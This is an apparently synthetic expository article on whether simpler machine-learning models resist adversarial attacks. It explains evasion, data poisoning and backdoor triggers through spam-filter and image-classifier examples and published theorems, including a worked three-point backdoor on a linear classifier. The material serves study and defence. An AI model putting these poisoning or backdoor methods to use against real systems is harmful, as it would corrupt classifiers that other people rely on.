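# Are simpler machine-learning models harder to attack? Model capacity, inductive bias and adversarial manipulation

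## Capacity, inductive bias and the two kinds of attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make a trained model fail and how to prevent it. An attacker can alter the inputs to a finished model or corrupt its training data beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether simple models resist these attacks better than flexible ones, and there are intuitive arguments for both views. A flexible model can fit almost any pattern in its training data, including one an attacker planted. A simple model can learn few such patterns, but it also cannot shape its decision boundary to stay far from the examples it should classify correctly.

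### What makes a model flexible

Suppose a toy spam filter receives two numbers for each email: the count of words from a list typical of spam, and the count of words that the recipient's colleagues often use. Each email is then a point in a plane, which the filter has to divide into a spam region and a legitimate region. A linear classifier divides the plane with one straight line. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to one number at a time, such as whether the email has more than four spam words, and these tests cut the plane into rectangles. A neural network passes the two numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and its boundary can take almost any curved shape.

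The model class is the set of functions that a learning method can choose from, such as all straight lines, all trees up to a certain depth, or all functions that a network of a given design can compute. Capacity is the variety of patterns, including arbitrary labels, that a model can fit. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures capacity as the size of the largest set of points to which the model class can give every possible combination of two labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have some labelling that no line can reproduce.

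Trees and networks can have much more capacity. A tree with no depth limit can put each training email in its own rectangle, so it can reproduce any labels unless two emails share the same pair of numbers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters (adjustable weights) can fit any labelling of *n* examples described by *d* numbers each. For a thousand emails in the toy filter, that is 2,002 parameters, a tiny network by modern standards.

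Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make a learner favour some functions over others before it sees data. The linear filter has a strong inductive bias because it assumes that each extra spam word adds the same amount to the spam score, whatever else the email contains. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which rule some functions out, from soft inductive biases, which keep every function available but favour some over others. His running example is a high-order polynomial trained with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, training produces a straight line, because the higher-order terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data follow a curve, the higher-order terms are still available to fit it.

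### Four meanings of "simpler"

People may call one model simpler than another because its model class is smaller, as when an engineer replaces a neural network with a linear classifier. They may instead mean that it is regularized, or trained with a penalty or constraint that favours smaller or smoother functions. The most common kind of regularization, weight decay, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Often people just mean that the model has fewer parameters. Sometimes they mean that it has a built-in structure, such as an invariance, which guarantees that certain changes to the input don't change the answer. The standard example is the convolutional network for images. Its designers took a fully connected network, removed many of the connections and made the rest share weights across positions, so that a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears in the picture.

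These properties often occur together, which is why people still use the single word "simple" for them, but experiments can separate them. Regularization need not reduce what a network can fit. Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the million or so photographs in ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, and a large network trained with regularization still matched the random labels on about 90% of its training images. In their smaller experiments, however, one network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels once they applied weight decay, so the effect depends on the network's design. A built-in structure also doesn't always produce the property its designers wanted. Convolutional networks are designed to respond consistently when an image is shifted, but Wilson cites measurements in which trained vision transformers, which lack this built-in constraint, responded more consistently,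 because sampling artefacts inside the convolutional networks break the symmetry in practice.

### Why counting parameters misleads

Parameter count is the easiest of these properties to look up but the least informative about how a trained network behaves. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The figures below come from runs without weight decay or random cropping.

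| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.34% | 50.51% |

All four networks can memorize noise almost perfectly, and the largest has only about half a million more parameters than the smallest. But on real photographs, the largest is 33 percentage points less accurate than the best. Network structure explains most of this gap, which is too large to attribute to size or raw capacity.

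Part of the explanation is how parameters map to functions. Randomly drawn network weights produce some functions far more often than others, and *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that the frequent ones are the simple ones. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), the probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, and both experiments and theory support an exponential relation between a function's probability and its complexity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) tested whether this simplicity bias contributes to networks' good performance or only accompanies some other property that does. It used a type of network in which widening the distribution of the initial weights weakens the bias. When the target function was simple, networks with a weaker bias were significantly less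 accurate on new data, which is decent evidence that the bias helps cause good performance, at least in networks of that type.

Learning theory has a formula for the same idea. For a function *h* with prior probability *P*(*h*), fixed before anyone looks at the data, Wilson gives a bound that amounts to

$$R - \hat{R} \;\le\; \Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}$$

where $R$ is the expected error of *h* on new data, $\hat{R}$ its error on the *n* training examples, $\Delta$ the range of the error measure and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The number of parameters does not appear. With 10,000 examples, an error between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, a function with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can do at most 6 percentage points worse on new data than in training; for one with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ the limit is about 19 points.

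Larger networks may even have a stronger bias toward simplicity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) hypothesizes this about deep networks in general, and Wilson cites experiments in which larger language models generated simpler sequences than smaller ones, though he calls the reason an open question. Developers usually train larger language models on more text, so comparing a small model with a large one often means comparing two datasets as well. Wilson also notes that many of these larger models are not overparametrized, meaning that they do not have more parameters than training data points.

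Capacity still matters to security. Training favors simple functions when several functions fit the data, but an attacker who supplies some of the data can rule out some of those functions. The random-label experiments show that the spare capacity remains available despite this preference for simplicity.

### One spam filter, four attacks

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The two main kinds of attack differ in what the attacker changes. In evasion, the attacker changes an input at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. In poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

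In evasion, an attacker changes the input to a model but not the model itself, as spammers do to get past a filter. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, describes how spammers misspell words that would give a message away and add words typical of legitimate mail. Research on such tricks began in 2004 with linear spam filters, so deep networks did not create the problem. That research showed that a few edits could fool the filters and still leave the message readable.

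The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of poisoning by how widely the damage spreads and what triggers it. Availability poisoning, or indiscriminate poisoning, raises a model's error on ordinary inputs. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated it on SpamBayes, a popular filter that gives each word a spam score and combines the scores. They sent it emails containing tens of thousands of common words. Since the filter trained on these emails as spam, it began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and to keep legitimate mail out of the inbox. When 1% of 10,000 training messages came from the attacker, the filter was no longer worth using for most people. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the attacker's messages were very long. At a 2% share, they contained more than six times as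 many words as all the genuine mail together.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to vanish, and who therefore sends the victim spam that mentions the rival's company, products and staff. With 100 such emails against a mailbox of 5,000, and each word of the target message guessed with probability one half, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The narrower aim also makes this attack harder to catch. A defence that rejected any training email that visibly lowered the filter's accuracy caught every email of the indiscriminate kind in a small test, but it could not tell the targeted ones from normal spam, because their effect falls on a message that has not arrived yet. (Nelson and colleagues call this attack "targeted availability", since it blocks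 legitimate mail; NIST files targeted poisoning under integrity.)

A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. To plant one in the spam filter, the attacker would add training messages that contain a rare phrase and are labelled "legitimate". The filter would work normally until the attacker sent spam containing that phrase. Unlike other forms of poisoning, a backdoor requires the attacker to influence both the training data and the later input. The attacker would also need more power than Nelson and colleagues assumed, because their attacker's emails were always labelled as spam in training.

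SpamBayes is a simple model by most standards, and it makes the strong assumption that words count independently of one another. An attacker could exploit this assumption by adding more words, which could only help the attack because adding one word never changes another word's score.

### How researchers measure an attack

An attack's success depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as the attacker's powers. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, which makes the attack a worst-case test. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access, so they train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute, and use the result against the real target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) found in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that the success of a transfer attack depends on the substitute as well as the target. A failed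 transfer attack may therefore only mean that the attacker picked a poor substitute.

For evasion, Demontis and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(y, x', w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* the altered one, *y* the correct label, *w* the model's parameters and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and the subscript *p* shows which norm measures the change. If an attacker changes three pixels of an image by 3, 0 and 4 units, the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the changes, 7; the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance, 5; and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. A budget in ℓ∞ typically leads to faint changes across the whole picture, and one in ℓ₁ to strong changes in a few pixels. A model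 that withstands attacks under one norm may fail under another, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

A white-box attacker generally follows the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each input feature changes. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. Poisoning is harder to optimize because every change to the training data also changes the model the attacker is trying to damage.

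Adversarial training uses the same procedure as a defence. At each stage of training, the developer attacks the current version of the model, adds the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and updates the parameters so that the model classifies them correctly. NIST counts it among the few defences against evasion that have remained effective, though it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs.

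Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by the strongest attack tried within the perturbation budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. If a filter sorts 950 of 1,000 emails correctly, but only 600 after an attacker edits them, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Attack success rate is more informative for a backdoor, which may barely change clean accuracy. Robust accuracy may overstate a model's robustness because a better attack could lower it, and NIST describes a history of defences that seemed strong against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength because the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may not remain so as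 the attack gets stronger.

These ideas lead to three positions on whether simpler models are more secure. The first is that flexible models give an attacker more to exploit, so a smaller model class or stronger regularization protects the model. The second, opposing position is that resisting attacks is a complicated task that takes more capacity than accuracy on clean data. The third is that protection depends less on how flexible a model is than on whether its built-in assumptions match the changes an attacker can make.

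## The view that flexible models give an attacker more to use

Three arguments support the position that simple models are safer. First, a flexible model may react more sharply to small changes in its input, which would make it easier to evade. Second, it may have room to learn an attacker's backdoor rule alongside the real one. The third argument links the two kinds of attack, since a model that can fit wrong labels in its training data may become easier to evade afterwards. Researchers have proved a version of each argument, but the proofs rely on assumptions about the learner and the data that real systems only partly meet.

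### Steep responses

Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is almost a straight slope. Demontis and colleagues use this fact to estimate how much damage a small change to an input can do. If the attacker changes the input *x* by an amount δ, the loss becomes approximately

$$\ell(y, x+\delta, w) \;\approx\; \ell(y, x, w) + \delta^{\top} \nabla_x \ell(y, x, w)$$

where ∇ₓℓ is the input gradient, a list with one slope for each feature. The last term multiplies each feature's change by its slope and adds up the products. It is the only part the attacker controls, and its largest value within the perturbation budget ε is

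$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \delta^{\top} \nabla_x \ell \;=\; \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that measures the budget. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual, while ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Suppose a model has three features with slopes 0.3, 0 and −0.4, and the budget is 0.1. Under an ℓ₂ budget, the attacker does best by following the gradient, which raises the loss by 0.05. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every feature by the full 0.1, so the absolute values of the slopes add up and the loss rises by 0.07. Under an ℓ₁ budget, the attacker does best by changing only the steepest feature, which raises the loss by 0.04.

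The number of features also matters. If an image has 784 pixels and the loss has a slope of only 0.01 with respect to each, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can raise the loss by 0.78. With ten such pixels, the rise would be 0.01. An attack on a model with many inputs can therefore succeed with changes too faint to see.

The target's gradient also limits transfer attacks. Under an ℓ₂ budget of ε, the rise in the target's loss is the product of ε, the length of the target's gradient, and the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the substitute's. The cosine is at most one, so a target with a small gradient is hard to damage whichever substitute the attacker trains.

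Regularization matters because it shrinks the input gradient. A linear classifier gives each input *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*. For evasion attacks, Demontis and colleagues use this score as the loss, with its sign set so that wrong answers have a higher loss. The input gradient is then exactly as long as the weight vector *w*, so weight decay, which keeps *w* short, directly makes the score less sensitive to changes in the input. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the weights of all the layers multiplied together, so the effect of weight decay is less direct. Still, when Demontis and colleagues increased the weight decay of a small network that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s, its gradients shrank and it made fewer errors under attack.

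They apply the same reasoning to poisoning, where the attacker adjusts a training point and the loss is measured on clean data after the model is retrained. For a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible gap, the gradient is proportional to the poisoned point's influence in training. Weak regularization allows a single point more influence, so each poisoned point can change the model more.

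Demontis and colleagues caution that gradients are only comparable between models trained with the same learning algorithm, such as two SVMs with different regularization settings. One reason is scale. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier and its constant term *b* by ten makes the gradient ten times larger but leaves the boundary where it was, so an attacker has to change the input just as much as before to cross it. The training objective usually sets the scale within one algorithm, but nothing sets a common scale for an SVM and a neural network. In Demontis and colleagues' evasion tests, the classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable, and nonlinear classifiers tended to hold up better than linear ones.

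The argument is a decent reason to regularize a model the developer has already chosen, but it doesn't show that replacing a network with a linear classifier would help. It is also only local, because a small gradient is evidence of robustness only if the function stays nearly linear across the whole perturbation budget. A decision tree has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, yet a tiny change to the input that crosses one of its thresholds can flip the prediction.

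### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a backdoor attack is possible. Their attacker takes inputs from one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, and labels them as the other class. To succeed, the attack must make the model misclassify nearly all triggered inputs while still classifying clean ones correctly. Manoj and Blum assume that some function in the model class labels all real data correctly, and that the learner picks a function with as few training errors as possible (empirical risk minimization).

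Their central quantity is memorization capacity. Let *h*\* be the correct classifier, *D* the distribution of real inputs and *H* the model class. The class can memorize *k* irrelevant sets if there are *k* non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ such that, for every possible choice of labels *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ, some function ĥ in *H* satisfies

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \;\text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

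The memorization capacity is the largest *k* for which this is possible. VC dimension also counts how many points a class can label in every possible way, but it doesn't require the class to label the real data correctly at the same time. Memorization capacity can therefore never be larger than the VC dimension, and it can be much smaller. It also depends on the data, so the same model class may have spare capacity on one problem and none on another.

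To judge a particular threat, Manoj and Blum count only the sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce. If the class can memorize at least one of them, a backdoor exists. The attacker needs a number of poisoned examples of the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}}$$

where ε_adv is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ here is the probability that the whole attempt fails. The proof is short. Some function fits the clean and the poisoned examples without a single error, so a learner that minimizes training error has to return such a function. Given enough poisoned examples, any function that fits them all will also treat most new triggered inputs as the attacker wants. A class that can memorize *k* such sets can hold *k* backdoors at once.

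The formula for the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success doesn't include the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share of a large training set can be tiny. The number of poisoned examples grows with the VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, which complicates the case for simple models.

If the memorization capacity is zero, no backdoor of this kind is possible. Such a backdoor would require a model that mislabels the set of all triggered inputs. If real inputs fall in that set with positive probability, the model makes mistakes on real data, so the attack affects clean inputs too. If real inputs essentially never fall there and the model gets everything else right, then its class can memorize the set, so the capacity is not zero.

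Three training points are enough to show the mechanism. The two clean points are (1, 0), labelled +, and (−1, 0), labelled −. The attacker adds (−1, 3), labelled +, which is the clean negative point with a trigger that raises the second feature by 3. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts + if the total is positive.

| Training point | Label | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 0.5) |
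|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), clean | + | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0), clean | − | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 3), poisoned | + | −1 (wrong) | 0.5 |

With weights (1, *a*), the poisoned point scores −1 + 3*a*, so the classifier fits all three points once *a* exceeds 1/3. The clean points have a second feature of zero, so *a* does not affect their scores and no test on clean data will reveal the backdoor. A model that uses only the first feature, however complicated, cannot fit all three points, because (−1, 0) and (−1, 3) have the same first feature but opposite labels.

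### Linear does not mean safe

The backdoored classifier in this example is linear. Manoj and Blum prove that whenever real data with *d* features occupy only an *s*-dimensional subspace, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least *d* − *s*. In the three-point case, this bound is 2 − 1 = 1. A linear spam filter with a weight for each of 50,000 words, trained on mail whose word counts span 20,000 dimensions, would have a capacity of at least 30,000. Such a filter is overparameterized in the sense that it has more weights than the real data can determine.

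The attacker may not need to know which directions the data do not use. When *d* is large enough compared with *s*, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given low-dimensional subspace.

Their example of zero capacity is also linear. The boundary passes through the origin, the real data fill a solid convex region up to the true boundary, and the attacker's triggers cannot move an input outside that region. Any tilt of the boundary would then misclassify some real inputs, so the attacker has nothing to use.

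Another example in the same paper isolates the effect of flexibility. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model can switch its answer between + and − a limited number of times along the line. If the correct classifier switches once and the learner can switch up to 11 times, the memorization capacity is at least five, because memorizing one extra point takes two switches. The real data cover the whole interval, so all the spare capacity comes from a model class that is more flexible than the task requires. The example is artificial, though, because the memorized sets are single points, so a trigger would have to turn every attacked input into exactly the same number.

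A backdoor doesn't need a direction that real data leave completely unused. Such a direction is easy to find in text, because a made-up word has a count of zero in all genuine mail, but images and sensor readings usually contain a little noise in every feature. Suppose the second feature of clean inputs in the three-point case varies between −0.1 and 0.1. With weights (1, 0.5), clean scores stay within 0.05 of 1 or −1, and adding the trigger to negative inputs gives them scores between 0.45 and 0.55. The backdoor still works because the gap between the classes leaves room to tilt the boundary and because the trigger goes far outside the normal range.

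The conditions for zero capacity exclude both of these, and I would expect few practical problems to satisfy them.

A developer can often do more by restricting the inputs. Clipping the second feature to its normal range, in training and in use, would block this trigger without changing the model class.

### A limit on the weights

Manoj and Blum also show how a regularized linear learner can notice poison. The learner requires every training example to score at least 1 in the direction of its label, and it caps the length of the weight vector at 1/γ. Here γ is the margin, the largest distance that a linear boundary can keep from all the clean examples. A model with a backdoor would have to give some negative input a score of −1 or less, and the same input with a trigger τ a score of at least 1. The trigger alone must therefore add at least 2 to the score:

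$$2 \;\le\; w^{\top}\tau \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\tau\| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|w\| \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\|\tau\|}$$

If the trigger's length is at most γ, the weight vector must have length at least 2/γ, twice the cap. With enough clean and poisoned examples, the learner cannot fit the whole training set, and the leftover error is a warning. This is closely related to the argument about steep responses, because a linear model that changes its answer over a short distance has to be steep, and the cap rules out steep models.

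The theorem does not cover the three-point case, because the trigger has length 3 and the margin is only 1. The inequality requires a weight vector of length at least 2/3, which the cap of 1 allows. A direct calculation shows that the cap still exposes the poison. The point (1, 0) can score 1 only if the first weight is at least 1, and the cap then leaves (1, 0) as the only possible weight vector. That vector gives the poisoned point a score of −1.

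But the cap has to be almost exactly right. Weights of (1, 2/3) meet the requirement for all three points, and their length is about 1.20, so a developer who set the cap at 1.21 would see no error. With a trigger of length 10, even a cap of 1.02 would be too loose. The developer also has to know the clean data's margin but has only the poisoned data. The largest possible margin on all three points is 0.83, and a cap based on that figure allows the backdoor.

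Even when the warning works, it doesn't identify the poisoned examples or guarantee that the trigger won't affect the trained model. It is also less useful on ordinary datasets, where some examples are hard to fit even without tampering.

### Memorized errors

Neural networks can fit wrong labels in their training data and still be accurate on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue that this overfitting is much more harmful when someone attacks the model. If a model has learned to give a wrong answer at one point, an attacker can take a correctly classified input nearby and move it to that point.

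Their theorem concerns data that fall into clusters. Suppose that there are *N* clusters, each of which fits in a ball of radius ρ and contains only one class. Together they hold at least a share *c*₁ of all inputs, and each holds at least *c*₂/*N*. Someone then flips each training label with probability η. If the number of training examples *m* satisfies

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{N}{\eta\, c_2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

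then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training data perfectly has an adversarial error of at least *c*₁ under a perturbation budget of 2ρ.

Each training example falls in a given cluster and is mislabelled with probability at least η*c*₂/*N*, so with *m* examples the chance that the cluster contains no mislabelled point is at most δ/*N*. Summing over the *N* clusters shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains a mislabelled point. Two points in the same cluster are at most 2ρ apart, so every input in every cluster is then within the attacker's reach of a point that the model gets wrong.

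For example, suppose 100 equally common clusters hold 90% of all inputs, the label error rate is 1%, and δ = 0.05. The condition then requires about 84,500 training examples, about 845 of them mislabeled. A classifier that fits every example can be wrong at those 845 points and right everywhere else, so it would make practically no errors on new test data. Yet an attacker could make it fail on at least 90% of inputs. More training data with the same error rate doesn't help, because the number of wrong labels grows too.

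The theorem covers every kind of model that fits the data perfectly, including simple ones. A simple model is protected only if it cannot fit the wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a task built from two images, a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one image or the other, flipped some of the labels, and trained a network with four fully connected layers. When the noise was weak, examples of the same digit were so alike that the network could not memorize the flipped labels, and its error stayed low both on clean inputs and under attack. With stronger noise, the examples differed enough for the network to fit every label. In some of these runs, its error on clean inputs stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply. The successful attack inputs lay close to mislabelled training points in the network's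 internal representation, as expected from the argument.

The network's design was the same throughout, so its capacity alone doesn't explain the difference. The data differed in whether it contained irrelevant detail that the network could use to single out the mislabelled examples. In a backdoor attack, unused features likewise let the network single out the examples that contain the trigger.

The theorem's weakness is that it requires an attack budget as large as the diameter of a cluster, and two photographs of the same kind of object usually differ by much more than the faint changes that researchers allow an attacker. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers in practice are far more vulnerable than memorized noise can explain, and that removing wrong labels doesn't make a model robust. In the same paper, they argue that standard training may produce boundaries that are too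 simple to resist attack, which counts against the view that flexibility helps the attacker.

### Learners that leave some errors unfitted

The theorem on memorized errors and the one that guarantees a backdoor both assume a learner that fits its training data perfectly. Many learners don't, because they accept some training error in exchange for smaller weights. The three-point case shows how this affects an attack. The training set has 1,000 clean examples at the two clean points and *k* copies of the poisoned point. The learner minimizes λ‖*w*‖² plus, for each example, the amount by which its score falls short of 1 in the direction of its label.

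The clean examples hold the first weight at 1. The poisoned ones pull the second weight *a* upward and the penalty pulls it back, so it settles at 3*k*/(2λ), up to a maximum of 2/3, where the poisoned examples no longer fall short. The backdoor works once *a* exceeds 1/3, which requires *k* > 2λ/9. With λ = 90, the attacker needs more than 20 poisoned examples, and with λ = 180, more than 40. In this example, stronger regularization increases the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs but doesn't prevent the attack.

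Ordinary regularization may be too weak to matter, since Zhang and colleagues' large regularized network still fitted most of its random labels. Stopping training early may help more. In Sanyal and colleagues' two-image experiment, the network had learned the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones after 20 iterations. Far fewer attacks succeeded at that point than after 160 iterations, when the network had fitted all the examples.

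Adversarial training also leaves some wrong labels unfitted. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a normally trained network fitted the entire training set. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 would have had random labels, and the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them.

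Manoj and Blum prove a related result for backdoors. If the possible triggers are known in advance, the learner can require each training example to keep its label under all of them. With enough data and under some technical conditions, it will either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or find that it cannot fit the data and reject the training set. In the three-point case, the clean point (−1, 0) would have to stay negative when its second feature rises by 3, which contradicts the poisoned label. The model class is unchanged, so spare capacity doesn't make a backdoor unavoidable when the possible triggers are known.

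It is less clear how far the backdoor theorems apply to neural networks. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) restates the framework and still assumes that some function in the model class labels all real data correctly. A large network may well meet that condition. But the proofs also use the VC dimension to predict how a model will behave on new inputs, and Manoj and Blum note that this approach doesn't explain why networks generalize. Their result on detecting backdoors therefore doesn't automatically cover deep learning.

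Spare capacity might even help against availability poisoning. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a flexible classifier can fit outlying poisoned points without changing how it treats the rest, whereas a rigid one has to move its whole boundary to fit them.

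## The view that resisting attack takes more capacity

To withstand evasion, a model has to correctly classify an input and every point the attacker can reach from it. On the second view, this is a more complicated task than classifying the input alone, and simple models, most clearly linear classifiers, are fragile because they cannot do it.

### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that linear behaviour is enough to make a model vulnerable to faint changes in its input, provided the input has many features. When researchers first found that such changes to an image could fool a neural network, they had suspected the network's extreme non-linearity, perhaps combined with too little regularization. That explanation implied that a simpler model should be safer.

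By the dual-norm formula, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move a linear classifier's score by up to ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of features and *m* is the average absolute weight. With 1,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, the attacker can move the score by 1.0. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.03 if every weight has absolute value 0.1. A model can therefore cope well with noise and still fail under attack.

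Goodfellow and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits by changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error on clean images had 99% error under attack. On all ten digits, the attack caused 99.9% error in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The lower figure isn't evidence that the network was more robust, because the attack takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, which is the best possible attack on a two-class linear model but only an approximation for a network.

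Errors shared by different models are better evidence for the linear explanation. If wrong answers came from accidental pockets in a very flexible function, two different models would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool the maxout network, then gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

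The explanation is weaker for deep networks because it assumes that a network is nearly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by tracing how a network's output changes along a line from a normal input to an attacked one. The two points lay in different linear regions, and the network was significantly less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. This undermines the claim that deep networks fail because they are too linear, but not the arithmetic for linear models.

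### What a hidden layer allows

A linear model can't keep its output constant around every training point and still give different points different outputs. A network with a hidden layer can if the layer has enough units, but ordinary training doesn't reward this. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained a maxout network on both clean and attacked digits, and enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Its error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A stronger attack might have caused more errors, so 17.9% probably understates the network's vulnerability.

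They also tried an ℓ₁ penalty on the first layer's weights. A coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the attack budget, was so strong that the network got stuck with more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but brought no benefit. A weight penalty treats every unit as if it faced its worst-case perturbation at the same time, and it keeps shrinking the weights even when the model already classifies an example by a wide margin.

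One result in the same paper doesn't fit the view that low capacity is the problem. A shallow radial basis function (RBF) network has little capacity and gives confident answers only for inputs near a few learned centre points. The attack raised its error to 55.4%, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. A system that can refuse to answer could use that low confidence as a warning. However, RBF units recognize little beyond what lies close to their centres, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train.

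### A task on which every linear classifier fails

Whether an attack succeeds depends on more than the shift ε*mn*, because evidence for the right answer also adds up across features. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed a task in which both sums are easy to calculate. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature is also +1 or −1, and matches the label with probability 0.51, independently of the others. A single feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but a linear classifier that adds up thousands of them and outputs the sign of the total is almost always right.

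Now suppose the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. On average, a feature contributes 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 towards the right answer, and the attacker can subtract 0.5 from that. With 10,001 features, the total averages about 200 on the correct side of zero, and the attacker can move it by about 5,000.

A slightly more complex classifier defeats the attack by rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them. A change of less than 1 can't push a feature past zero, so the rounding removes it. The following figures come from the binomial distribution and apply to classifiers that give equal weight to every feature they use.

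| Features used | Clean accuracy, either classifier | Robust accuracy, plain sum | Robust accuracy, round then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% | 51.5% |
| 101 | 58% | below 0.001% | 58% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | practically 0% | 97.7% |

With one feature, the plain sum is as robust as the other classifier but almost useless. With three features, it withstands the attack only if all three match the label. Changing the weights doesn't help, because for any weight vector *w*, the average score in favor of the correct label is at most 0.02‖*w*‖₁, and the attacker can subtract ε‖*w*‖₁. Nakkiran therefore proves that every linear classifier fails on at least a fixed share of attacked inputs, however many features there are. Linear classifiers have to trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy here, although the task itself doesn't require it.

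In a second construction, the robust classifier is far more complex than the fragile one. The input is a string of random bits *z* and one extra number, ε*g*(*z*), where *g* is a function that returns 0 or 1. The label is *g*(*z*). Without an attack, a trivial classifier can get every label right from the extra number alone. An attacker with budget ε can erase that number, and the model then has to compute *g* from the bits. For some functions *g*, this takes time exponential in the number of bits.

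Nakkiran designed both tasks to show that robustness can require complexity, and neither is evidence that photographs or emails behave this way. He also gives two other possible explanations for the failure to train robust classifiers. Learning one may take more data, or it may take more computation, even if the finished classifier is simple. He looks for explanations beyond "no robust classifier exists" because people seem to classify images robustly.

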